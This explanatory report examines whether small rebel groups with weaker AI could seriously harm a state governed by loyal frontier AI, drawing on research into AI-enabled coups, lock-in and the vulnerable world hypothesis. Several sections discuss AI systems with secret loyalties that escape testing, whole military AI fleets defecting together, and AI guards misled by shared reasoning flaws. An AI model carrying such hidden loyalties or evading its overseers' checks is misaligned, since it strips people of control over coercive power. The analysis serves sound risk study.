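# Could rebels or small groups with weaker AI seriously damage a state that controls powerful AI?

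## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

States have always had armed opponents, and their main advantage over small groups has mostly been having more soldiers, officials and money. AI may change what both sides can do. A government could hand most of its policing, defence and administration to AI systems, while its opponents could download weaker systems for free and buy drones in a shop. This report asks whether those opponents could still do the state serious harm, and whether that harm would weaken its hold on power. No such state exists yet, so the evidence has to come from theory, the history of insurgency, and what armed groups, hackers and untrained people can do with AI and cheap technology today.

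Imagine a country of fifty million people whose government controls frontier AI, the most capable systems in existence at the time. These systems monitor the borders and the cities' camera feeds, assign patrols and collect taxes. In a poor border province, about three hundred people want to remove the government. They have an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision), a few dozen commercial drones and perhaps a million dollars. Reuters' *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) described insurgents in Mali who already threaten bases and aircraft with commercial drones that cost a few hundred dollars.

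The country in this example is an AI-governed state, in which AI systems loyal to its rulers or its constitution carry out most coercion and administration. Such a state could be a dictatorship or a democracy. The three hundred are a non-state actor, an organised group that acts without any government's authority. They are also rebels, because they fight their own state. Their model is sub-frontier AI, which means any AI less capable than the most advanced models, including older and smaller models.

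The capability gap between the two sides has two parts. The state has better AI, and it has more copies of it. The difference in copies could become large. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that matches human experts, provided each copy computes about as efficiently as a brain. Each copy would work 8,760 hours a year, against about 1,800 for an American employee. A copy that also thought ten times faster than a person would do a month of human thinking in a day.

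Suppose the state runs ten million copies and the rebels run ten. If a defector brings the rebels the state's best model, the gap in quality closes, but the state still has a million times as many copies. How much the extra copies help depends on the task. Monitoring every camera in a country takes an enormous number of copies, but they don't need to be very capable. Finding a software flaw that everyone else has missed takes a good model, and extra copies of a poor one help only up to a point.

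The capability gap is also different from uplift, which is how much more a group can achieve with AI than the same people could without it. The three hundred could have far weaker AI than the state and still be much more dangerous than they were five years earlier.

### Four levels of harm

"Serious harm" is too loose a phrase to argue about. It helps to separate four levels.

Local harm is death or destruction in one place that leaves the country as a whole still functioning. For example, in November 2026 drones dropped about twenty explosive devices on a patrol near Tibú, by the Venezuelan border, killing four Colombian soldiers, according to The Rio Times' *Four Colombian Soldiers Die in Drone Attack* (2026).

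Substantial damage means thousands of deaths, the loss of an essential national service for weeks, or worse. Nineteen hijackers did this much damage on 11 September 2001, when they killed nearly three thousand people in the United States.

Damage threatens the regime when the rulers may lose the territory or obedience they need to govern. In early 2012, Tuareg rebels repeatedly defeated the army in northern Mali. In March, soldiers who blamed the president for those defeats overthrew him, and within about two weeks the rebels and their allies held the main towns of the north.

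A catastrophe, in this report, is an event that kills millions of people or breaks down society across a country or the world. No non-state actor has come close to causing one. The usual comparison is the influenza pandemic of 1918, a natural event that killed tens of millions. The fear about AI is that it might one day let a few people deliberately cause harm on that scale.

A group that can do harm at one level may be unable to reach the next. Colombia shows how wide the first gap is. Armed groups there carried out 318 explosive-drone attacks in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the Bogotá think tank Fundación Ideas para la Paz, reported in The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia's Defences* (2026). Since 2024 such attacks had injured 456 people and killed 31, or about eleven deaths a year. At that rate two thousand deaths would take more than 150 years, and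 at ten times the rate nearly 20. Repeating small attacks is therefore a very slow way to do substantial damage. To do it quickly, a group needs the harm to multiply after the attack, through a service on which millions of people depend or a disease that spreads from person to person.

Moving from substantial damage to a threatened regime is a different kind of step, because the number of deaths doesn't measure how threatened a regime is. After the attacks of September 2001, the American armed forces remained loyal and the president's approval rating rose to around ninety per cent. Mali's president lost power after far fewer deaths. The two cases differed in how soldiers and citizens responded, and therefore in the government's legitimacy, meaning the population's acceptance of its right to rule. A government with more legitimacy needs less force to rule. A group may therefore threaten a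 weak regime without doing substantial damage, or do terrible damage to a strong regime and leave it stronger.

An AI-governed state would change these levels in ways that are hard to predict. The attack at Tibú killed a corporal and three professional soldiers. If machines had been on that patrol, the state would have lost some equipment instead. If the AI systems really are loyal, there would also be no garrison to turn against the president, as Mali's did. But civilians could still be killed, and they would depend more heavily on whatever systems ran the country.

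### Rebellion from outside, coup from inside

Doing harm is easier than taking power, because a group can do harm by succeeding once, but to hold power it must get other people or machines to keep obeying it. For example, if the three hundred rebels somehow wrecked the tax office, they still would not be able to collect taxes.

But small groups often take power. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Sixty soldiers were enough to seize power in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten were enough in Ghana in 1981. The imaginary rebels outnumber both forces combined, so their problem cannot be a lack of people.

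Rebels lack a place inside the state apparatus, so a guerrilla commander who announced that he had taken power would persuade no one. Davidson explained how a coup by insiders works in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on risks from AI, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to make every unit believe that the others have already accepted the new rulers. They seize a radio station and a few important buildings and announce that they have won. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers take the silence as evidence that they have. A tenth of the army can prevail this way over a majority that preferred the old government, because members of that majority cannot safely find out what the others think.

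Loyal AI would further strengthen the insiders' position. Coup leaders have so far needed the rest of society to cooperate afterwards, and Davidson mentions a case in Ghana in which discontent was so widespread that the soldiers handed power back. A new ruler with machines to replace officials and workers who refuse might not need that cooperation. Forethought says the risk would rise with AI systems loyal to a single leader, AI systems with a secret loyalty that inspectors fail to detect, and exclusive access for a few people to the most powerful capabilities. Davidson thinks it would be enough for a tenth of the military systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

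All three depend on control over frontier AI, which is why Forethought expects the danger to come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Rebels with a downloaded model have no such control. They could try to build their own army, but that is slow, involves many people and is hard to hide, so a government would notice and stop it long before it could challenge the national forces. Forethought describes how AI could avoid these obstacles by designing and manufacturing weapons quickly and in secret, but this would require both a near monopoly on advanced AI and enough factories to build the weapons. Seizing the state's military AI by hacking would likewise require cyber capabilities far beyond everyone else's, which rebels with weaker AI would not have.

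A rebellion starts outside the state's machinery and a coup starts inside it, and a state might be nearly immune to one but very vulnerable to the other. Each can still make the other more likely. Forethought expects rulers in a crisis to deploy military AI hastily, with weak safeguards, and cites research linking upheaval to coups. Rebels who could never govern might do enough damage to give a general or a president an opportunity for a coup. Something similar happened in Mali in 2012, without AI.

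### What it costs to attack and to defend

Whether the rebels can do much harm from outside depends partly on what it costs to stop them. The offence-defence balance is the amount a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. International relations scholars developed the idea to judge how likely states were to go to war. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to AI. They suspect that attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. They also stress that the same AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another, and that the overall balance is still contested.

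Colombia again provides rough figures. Its Defence Ministry detected about 9,000 attempted drone attacks in 2025 and reported that it jammed roughly 96 per cent of them, which leaves about 360. If each drone cost $500, the attackers spent $4.5 million that year, or $12,500 for each drone that got through, which is a respectable result for the defence. To do better, the previous government announced a national anti-drone shield worth about $1.8 billion, which the present defence minister says nobody ever structured or financed. Had the shield been built and stopped every drone, the state would have paid $400 for every dollar the attackers spent that year. If attacks continued at the same rate for ten years, the figure would fall to $40. Even that probably overstates the imbalance, because a shield would have other uses.

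A ratio of forty to one may be ruinous for a poor state, but a rich country of fifty million people could easily afford it here. The three hundred rebels have a million dollars, so cancelling all of it at that rate would cost the state forty million. An attacker's advantage matters only where it is larger than the defender's advantage in wealth.

The calculation treats a drone that gets through as a tolerable loss, and in cold terms a government can tolerate it if each drone kills only a handful of people. But if a single attack could kill millions, a defence that stops 96 attempts in 100 has failed. The defender must then stop every attempt or limit the damage from the one that succeeds, so we learn little from the cost of stopping most of them.

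### How far present states are from the imagined one

The state this question describes is quite far from any that exists today. No government runs its army, police and administration mainly on AI, and the best AI is mostly not made by governments. When Forethought published its analysis in April 2025, a few organisations, mostly private companies, were developing frontier AI, and the most capable models are still privately owned. A state that wanted to govern through them would have to buy them, commandeer them or build its own.

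Armies also still depend on people. Forethought points out that dictators do too, because they need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions, and workers to keep the economy going. Each of them can refuse. Military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for whether an order is lawful. Models have improved a great deal since Forethought's analysis appeared, but better models do not by themselves replace the people in a chain of command. A state would become AI-governed when AI replaced those people. Present conflicts are therefore an imperfect guide, because they show what lightly equipped groups can do to states with human forces, and the AI on both sides is still changing.

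There are three competing views of the imagined state. The first is that a state with loyal AI in every post could find and suppress any rebels before they did it serious harm. The second is that a small group with weaker AI could still cause a catastrophe, because some attacks need to succeed only once. The third, which is older than AI, is that rebels need only make ruling a greater burden than the rulers are willing to bear, which they can do without winning or causing a catastrophe.

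## The case that an AI-governed state could suppress any rebels

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have made the most detailed argument that rebels could not bring down a state run by loyal AI. They first circulated it in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and the full version is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, would let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. The institution would have to survive any rebellion in that time, so they also had to explain why rebels would fail.

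Their argument is about what they call a dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of AI agents that stay loyal to it, and tries to keep its coercive power for as long as possible. The imaginary country of fifty million has the loyal agents, but it is one country among many and its dominance may well be contested, so the argument may not fully apply to it.

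### Why rebellions have succeeded

Finnveden and colleagues divide successful coups and revolutions into two kinds, which we can call defection and defeat. In a defection, people the state depends on, such as soldiers or the security forces, launch the coup or let it go ahead when they could have stopped it. In a defeat, the rebels win even though the state's supporters keep fighting them. Iran's revolution ended in a defection on 11 February 1979, when the generals declared the army neutral and the shah's last government fell the same day. Northern Mali in 2012 was closer to a defeat.

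Loyal AI would rule out defection, because there would be no soldiers to mutiny and no generals to declare themselves neutral. If the state were also powerful enough that rebels could not defeat its army, no rebellion could succeed.

Rebels have often grown strong by taking over the state's own men and weapons, so even a military defeat can depend partly on defection. The Chinese Communists won their civil war largely on the battlefield, but they also gained whole garrisons. In January 1949 the general holding Beijing surrendered the city without a battle, and the Communists absorbed much of his army. If a state's forces cannot change sides, its opponents have to build their strength from nothing.

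### Work that nobody can refuse to do

People can also bring down a government by refusing to work. In March 1920, right-wing plotters seized Berlin and declared a new German government, but it fell within a week because of a general strike and officials who refused to cooperate.

In a dominant institution, loyal AI agents would do all the work the institution needs to survive, including commanding its forces, gathering intelligence, and producing energy and goods. By assumption they do this at least as well as people, who already manage it. The institution would lose nothing essential if everyone else stopped working, so its opponents could hurt it only through active destruction. Finnveden and colleagues don't see the size of the job as an obstacle either, since China's government already administers close to a fifth of the world's population. They also think perfect loyalty may not be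 necessary in every post, because some tasks could go to less trustworthy systems under supervision, or to several separate services that are unlikely to fail together.

The loyal agents would also outnumber the population, so they could watch it as closely as the institution needed. An attempt to overthrow the whole institution would probably take many steps that look dangerous, and the agents could discover the plot at any of them. If a plot took thirty steps, each with a 10% chance of discovery, it would escape detection about 4% of the time. But this assumes that the chances of discovery at each step are independent, and plotters who found one blind spot could use it to hide every step.

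### Copies in many places

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a state need not have anything irreplaceable for rebels to destroy. Software is easy to copy, and a rich institution could spread its information, its AI systems and the resources it needs for recovery across the Earth. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action on the same scale would then end the institution.

The economist Philip Trammell asked on the forum how much copying this would take, and Finnveden worked out an example in which the institution keeps its vital data at five sites. Each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its copy on any given day, and the institution replaces a lost copy within a day. It loses the data only if all five sites fail on the same day, and the chance of that on any given day is one in a thousand trillion. The chance that the data survive for a billion years is about 99.96 per cent.

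The calculation works for accidents, because an earthquake in one city doesn't make a fire in another more likely, but attackers can coordinate. Copies therefore protect a state very well from rebels who can hit one site, or even four, but poorly from anyone who can reach every site at once. Three hundred people with a few dozen drones could not physically attack every site in a large country on the same day.

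Copying everything would take a lot of storage, however. Finnveden added a further fivefold safeguard against errors inside each computer, which brought the total to 25 units of storage for every unit of data. Trammell asked whether a civilisation that used 24/25 of its storage for backups would fall behind its competitors. Finnveden agreed that this would be a serious handicap if it applied to all data, but thought the burden would be small for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. A state under competitive pressure would presumably set similar priorities for its physical assets, and protect the core of the government much better than a provincial power station. Rebels might therefore still leave a province without electricity, even though they could not destroy the government.

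The imaginary state also has less territory than a dominant institution over which to spread its copies. It can use only its own country, unless it trusts other governments to host some of them. Destroying the state would require damage across the whole country, which is a great deal, but much less than damage across the whole world.

### What the state would have to control

If the institution had enough copies of loyal agents, it could perhaps leave people alone in most respects. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it would need to control who can get military capabilities, prevent people from escaping its reach, and possibly limit the spread of some ideas. They consider this list more speculative than their claim that control is possible at all.

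Opponents of an AI-governed state would most obviously need military capability. They would need an army of their own to hold out against the state, and even if they only wanted to destroy it, they would have to destroy it everywhere.

They use "escape" to mean space travel. A group that left the Earth without permission could found its own civilisation and eventually become a threat. For the rebels in the border province, the equivalent is crossing the border, after which the state can follow them only by agreement or by war. Even dominance in space might be contested. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and how rivals might fight back if America tried to shut them out.

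Dictators today censor ideas partly because their own soldiers and officials might come to believe them. Rulers with loyal AI would have much less reason to censor, since people who disagreed with them could do little about it. Finnveden and colleagues make two partial exceptions. Some AI systems might stay loyal only as long as they never encounter certain arguments, although they think this unlikely. Some technologies might also endanger this particular state. For instance, it might rely on a less effective kind of AI because that AI's goals are more stable, and it would then have to stop anyone else from building a better kind or end up with the weaker AI itself.

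### One country among rivals

The word "uncontested" is important because *AGI and Lock-in* treats foreign intervention as a separate cause of instability. One of its examples is Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lost a world war after twelve years. That danger would disappear if the world were unified, for example under a world government. In the forum discussion of the paper, one of its three authors agreed that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice, but he still saw a non-trivial chance that one institution would dominate. He also thought that several powers might agree to create a joint institution, or that each might become stable if defence became much easier than attack.

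Rival states can help rebels. In the 1980s the United States, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan supplied Afghan fighters with weapons they could not have made or bought themselves, and the Soviet army left in 1989. A rival government with frontier AI could let the three hundred use its best models and data centres. They would still be three hundred people in a poor province, but much of the capability gap would be gone. The state's advantage, which is supposed to rule out defeat, would then depend on what the rival government decided.

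Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, extends the argument to single countries. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, make military and police AI systems obey it, and store copies in several places. It could periodically reload the original version to check that the goals of later versions had not changed. MacAskill thinks a country could do this within its borders without dominating the world. The arrangement could last indefinitely if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of world power. He expects advanced technology to give leaders the ability to prevent internal rebellion, unless someone deliberately limits that ability.

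He also describes treaties that AI systems would enforce on both sides. Two rival states could use such a treaty to stop arming each other's rebels, provided that each could inspect the other's military AI well enough to trust the results.

MacAskill's other source of stability could work against the state. If defending territory took far fewer resources than conquering it, even weak countries could hold out against strong ones, and the balance between them might last. But the same technology could also protect rebels who had seized a province, so the government could need far more resources to retake it than the rebels needed to hold it.

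Rivalry between states may not last either. A commenter on *Multilateral lock-in*, another forum post, pointed out that European countries eventually stopped fighting each other and that most of them now cooperate in the European Union. Rebels could lose a foreign patron if it reconciled with the state they were fighting, but they could also gain one if a friendly neighbour of that state became hostile.

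### Unreliable AI and unfinished automation

Finnveden and colleagues call their case for resisting outside disruption solid, but they are less certain about alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the intended goals and keep doing so. Michael Plant, another reader on the forum, noted that they assumed a solution to alignment, which many people worried about AI consider unachievable. Finnveden replied that they claimed only that a solution was possible with enough time and effort, and left open whether anyone would find it.

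If alignment failed completely, the rulers would lose control to their own machines, and rebels would be a minor problem. A state whose AI is mostly reliable is a harder case. Suppose that 1% of its ten million AI copies, or a hundred thousand, are disobeying or malfunctioning at any moment. Human states survive with much less reliable staff. The state could also reset its systems often, test them in simulated crises, have other copies check their work, and settle important decisions by majority vote. These precautions work well as long as the failures are unrelated.

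A secret loyalty would be different, because it could be in every copy of the model. The whole army might then change sides together, a more complete defection than any human army has managed. Rebels would benefit if someone inside the state planted such a loyalty. Tests might miss it. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that a system could behave well except in situations that it can recognise and its testers cannot reproduce, and proposes extra supervision and tools for reading the system's internal workings. Nobody yet knows how well these would work against a deliberate plot. *Here Are The Pathways*, an article on the forum LessWrong, calls AI-enabled coups a convincing threat that has had little empirical study.

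Loyal systems can also be wrong. In the same discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, imagined an argument that convinces an AI by exploiting a flaw in its reasoning, which every other AI in its civilisation shares. He doubted that anyone could build a filter to catch such arguments reliably. Finnveden broadly agreed. He said that an "unreasonably conservative" civilisation could confine most of its AI to narrow jobs, but that this seemed a bad idea. Dai was thinking about values over very long periods, but his point also applies to rebels, who would not need to win an AI guard's loyalty if they could mislead it.

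While a state is still replacing its soldiers and officials with AI, the people who remain can defect. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists, and they expect rulers to add stability gradually. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that can secure itself for ten years uses that time to prepare for the next twenty, and those twenty to prepare for forty.

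Suppose, for illustration, that the government has a ten per cent chance of falling in the first ten years, five per cent in the next twenty, two and a half per cent in the next forty, and so on. Its chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 81 per cent, with more than half of the total risk in the first decade. If the risk stayed at ten per cent in every decade, the government would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving a century. Rebels who understood this would act early, while the state still depended on people who could refuse orders.

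### How much harm a state could survive

Even if the state passes all these tests and no rebels can overthrow it, its people could still die in very large numbers. Finnveden and colleagues write that natural pandemics would not threaten an AI civilisation, mainly because AI has no biological body and the civilisation would not need people for anything. They also expect future technology to make pandemics much easier to contain. But their main reason explains only why the institution would survive. If a disease killed one person in ten in a country of fifty million, five million people would be dead, while the AI systems kept the power stations running and the army at its posts, and the government stayed in power.

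A dictator who cared only about staying in power might count the state's survival as a success even if its population was not protected, but a state whose constitution required its AI to protect the population would have failed at its main task. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change its policies by voting, so a state of this kind is possible. They add that if a new technology turned the population against the institution, it could not keep its power, obey the people and leave their beliefs alone all at once.

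They have two reservations about their conclusion, both about harm that a small group might do. The first is that preventing worldwide destruction might require extensive surveillance. They reply that every civilisation that wants to avoid destruction would face the same problem, so this is not a special objection to a dominant institution. That is fair, but it also means that military dominance might not be enough to stop a weak group from doing enormous damage. The second reservation, and their main uncertainty, is cybersecurity. A hack might cause worldwide problems in a centralised world that a less centralised one would avoid, and copies help little if they all have the same flaw.

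The harm done by preventing such attacks also matters. Riedel explained on the forum that he and his co-authors had argued mostly that lock-in was technologically feasible, not that it was likely or desirable. Dai replied that the expected loss of value was more important. If the only way to make a civilisation permanent destroyed 99 per cent of its potential value, he wrote, people would want to know that first. A government that could stop every rebel only by watching every home and closing every laboratory would face a similar choice. How many such measures it would need depends on how much damage a few people with weaker AI could do before anyone stopped them.

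## The case that small groups could cause catastrophe with weaker AI

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make.

In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment "easy nukes", anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in 1933 and tries to keep it secret, but other physicists are bound to discover it too. The American government could close every physics department, but that would make people wonder what it was hiding. After a few cities had been destroyed, it could confiscate batteries and ban glass, but it would never find every piece. The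 optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, paid informers, police raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another one.

Very few people would want to destroy a city, but only a few would be needed. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be more than about eight thousand people worldwide. By comparison, only several hundred cities have more than a million inhabitants.

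Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people have apocalyptic ones. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is so high that the death of every person in the imaginary country of fifty million would not by itself reach it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to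 be confident that it is false.

A weapon that is harder to make than a bomb of glass and a battery can still threaten everyone if a single use does enough harm. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if it took five semi-skilled people a year to make one small, bulky nuclear bomb. But if the same five people could spend the year making a disease that kills billions after a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

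### The argument applied to AI

Bostrom was writing about technology in general. The argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI can help people design or make cheap weapons that are extremely destructive.
2. The price of any given AI capability falls over time.
3. At least one of these weapons has no defence that a state can afford.
4. Someone will want to use it.

If all four are true of the same weapon, somebody will eventually attack with it. The attackers' AI only has to be good enough for the job. Once a model that can help with the weapon is free to download, the three hundred rebels have the help they need, even if the state's models are ten times better. The state's better AI protects it only if that AI can find the attackers, block the attack or limit the damage.

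Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry most about biological weapons and about cyberattacks on services such as power and water. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. As an example of what a small group can already do, they cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They think a similar group with AI could do far worse, and point out that some models without safeguards already outperform experts on virology tests. Those tests are written, however, so they don't show how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

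Dangerous skills are also hard to separate from useful ones. A model that helps medical researchers study viruses, or helps companies find flaws in their own software, contains much of the knowledge an attacker would want. The ability to design weapons could arise as a side effect of ordinary commercial progress, without anyone setting out to build it, and become cheap along with everything else the model can do.

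### How the number of groups changes the odds

Even if every group is very likely to fail, one may succeed if enough groups try. Suppose that 1,000 groups each have a 0.1 per cent chance of success in a year, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that they all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. With ten groups, that chance is about 1 per cent.

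If n groups each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. Extra years have the same effect as extra groups, so a hundred groups trying for ten years pose the same risk as a thousand groups trying for one. To keep the yearly risk from a thousand groups to 1 per cent, the state would have to cut each group's chance from about one in a thousand to about one in a hundred thousand.

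But the groups' chances of success may not be independent, because they could all face the same obstacle. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that small groups can make the weapon at all. If they can, each has a 1 per cent chance of success per year, and if they can't, none can succeed. The average chance per group is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one success among the thousand falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

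A year without an attack would then be strong evidence that the weapon was out of reach, since a thousand groups would almost never all fail if it were within their reach. If the groups were independent, such a year would be luck, and the risk in the following year would still be 63 per cent. The world has had many years without an attack, so it matters a great deal which case is closer to the truth. Even if a shared obstacle is stopping the groups, the reassurance would last only until that obstacle disappeared, perhaps because someone released a better model.

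The state could also learn from failed attempts. Suppose the first group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each failure lets the state reduce the next group's chance by 1 per cent of its previous value. The chance that any group ever succeeds is then about 10 per cent, no matter how many try. If each failure reduces the chance by only 0.1 per cent, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one of the first thousand attempts succeeds. A state is therefore much safer if it investigates every failure thoroughly.

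Attackers can also learn from failures. If each failure instead raised the next group's chance by 1 per cent of its previous value, a hundred attempts would carry a 16 per cent risk rather than about 10. The state probably learns more than attackers do, because the police can seize a failed group's equipment and question its members, while other groups may never hear of the attempt. But the state can't learn from failures it doesn't notice.

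A state can tolerate occasional successful attacks with weak weapons, such as the drones in Colombia, so the calculation is alarming only for weapons that can kill millions of people in one attack.

### How few people want mass death

One objection to the argument is that a thousand groups is a lot, since hardly anyone wants to kill millions of people. If one person in a million did, the imaginary country would have fifty such people. If each could act alone with a 0.1 per cent chance of success each year, the yearly risk would be about 5 per cent. If the weapon took five people, they could form at most ten groups, which would lower the risk to about 1 per cent, and they would first have to find one another without meeting an informer. An AI system that did the work of four team members would let each of the fifty act alone again, so AI could increase the danger without making the weapon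 any more destructive.

A disease could also start abroad. If all eight thousand people in the world's apocalyptic residual had the same 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, at least one of them almost certainly would.

These figures assume that everyone in the minority tries every year, which is surely wrong. The "one in a million" is also an informed guess, because nobody has measured how many people would use such a weapon if they could. Bostrom names two organisations, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Two well-known cases in several decades look closer to the example with ten groups than the one with a thousand. But people who now think such weapons are out of reach might try to make them if doing so became easy.

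Few people today have both the wish to commit mass murder and the skill to do it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that many terrorists are relatively well educated. But in remarks quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he adds that most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and that the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI. If he is right, AI could increase the number of capable attackers even if no more people wanted mass death than before.

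Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because we don't know how destructive the weapon will be. A new technology might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these as roughly equally likely. That range spans about four powers of ten, while halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten. Halving would therefore prevent devastation in only about one case in thirteen. In the others, either enough attackers would remain to cause it, or there were already too few.

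Most rebels do not belong to this minority. The three hundred want to govern a province where their families live, and an epidemic would kill those families too. They might find it useful to threaten an epidemic, but the people most likely to start one have no political programme. A state could therefore suffer a catastrophe that its organised opponents never wanted.

### What knowledge cannot supply

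AI mainly provides knowledge, but a group that wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment, money, practice and secrecy. Even perfect advice on building a nuclear weapon would not give rebels the several kilograms of plutonium they need. Biological weapons depend more on expertise and less on rare materials, which is why most of the concern about AI-assisted weapons is about them.

To see how much AI advice could help, suppose a project has five obstacles and a group has a 25 per cent chance of overcoming each. Its chance of overcoming all five is about 0.1 per cent, as in the earlier calculation. If two of the obstacles are gaps in knowledge, and AI raises the chance of overcoming each of those to 75 per cent, the group's overall chance rises ninefold, to about 0.9 per cent. Even flawless advice on both would raise it only to about 1.6 per cent, because the group would still have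 to overcome the other three obstacles.

Such a group would still almost certainly fail. But with ten groups, the yearly risk would rise from 1 per cent to more than 8 per cent. An uplift that seems unimpressive for a single group would therefore frighten someone responsible for the whole country.

Aum Shinrikyo's history can support either side of the argument. The cult had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, yet its attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody. A good AI model might have made an enormous difference if the cult failed for lack of expertise, but little difference if it failed because its members lacked practice and patience.

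A state can also strengthen the obstacles that AI does not remove. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff at some laboratories, closer tracking of key equipment, and a rule that only a few closely monitored companies may synthesise DNA for customers. Such measures could lower every group's chance of causing a catastrophe without the state having to identify the groups, but they would not work against a weapon made from materials as common as glass.

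### Whether defences could catch up

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in both biological attacks and cyberattacks on infrastructure. A new disease spreads while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. Power and water systems often run for years on software with known flaws, because the operators cannot switch it off for repairs or because its developer has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the defenders' task to the American attempt in the 1980s to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which never became impenetrable despite heavy spending.

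They concede that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from neglect, which a state with ten million AI copies could reduce. It could rewrite abandoned programs and check every system for flaws before the rebels did. It would still need to buy spare equipment to keep the power on during the work, but it has far more money than the rebels.

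The case for defence is weaker in biology. Better AI might find a treatment in days, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease spread. Outbreak monitoring and better air filters, both of which Bostrom recommends, can work against a disease nobody has seen before, but someone must install the filters before the attack.

The defenders must also succeed against every kind of weapon. Suppose that AI makes ten new kinds of weapon possible, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of having an affordable defence. If these chances are independent, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one weapon has no affordable defence. The premise that such a weapon will exist is therefore more plausible than it sounds, provided that there really are ten new kinds.

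A defence may do little good if it arrives late. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when a weapon becomes easy to make and closes when protection becomes affordable. If a hundred groups each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 per cent if the gap between weapon and protection lasts two years, and about 63 per cent if it lasts ten. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first or soon afterwards. The state's better AI could help a great deal with this if the state's rulers used enough of it for defence before they saw an attack.

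### From dangerous weapons to central control

If no defence works and someone will always want to attack, the state has to stop everyone who might make the weapon. Bostrom finds that no gentler measure is a general solution, because other people will rediscover whatever is kept secret, some materials are too common to control, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

He concludes that protection against every weapon of this kind would require policing that stops almost every attempt, and a world order that makes every state provide it. As an example of such policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its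 economic output. At that rate, the imaginary country would pay $7 billion a year.

The possibility that a few people could cause a catastrophe is the strongest argument that weak groups could hurt even a very powerful AI-governed state. It is also one of the best arguments for having such a state, because it gives citizens a reason to make the state more powerful. Rulers would have good reason to use this argument, and they might have a respectable excuse for not publishing their evidence, since it could teach people how to make the weapon.

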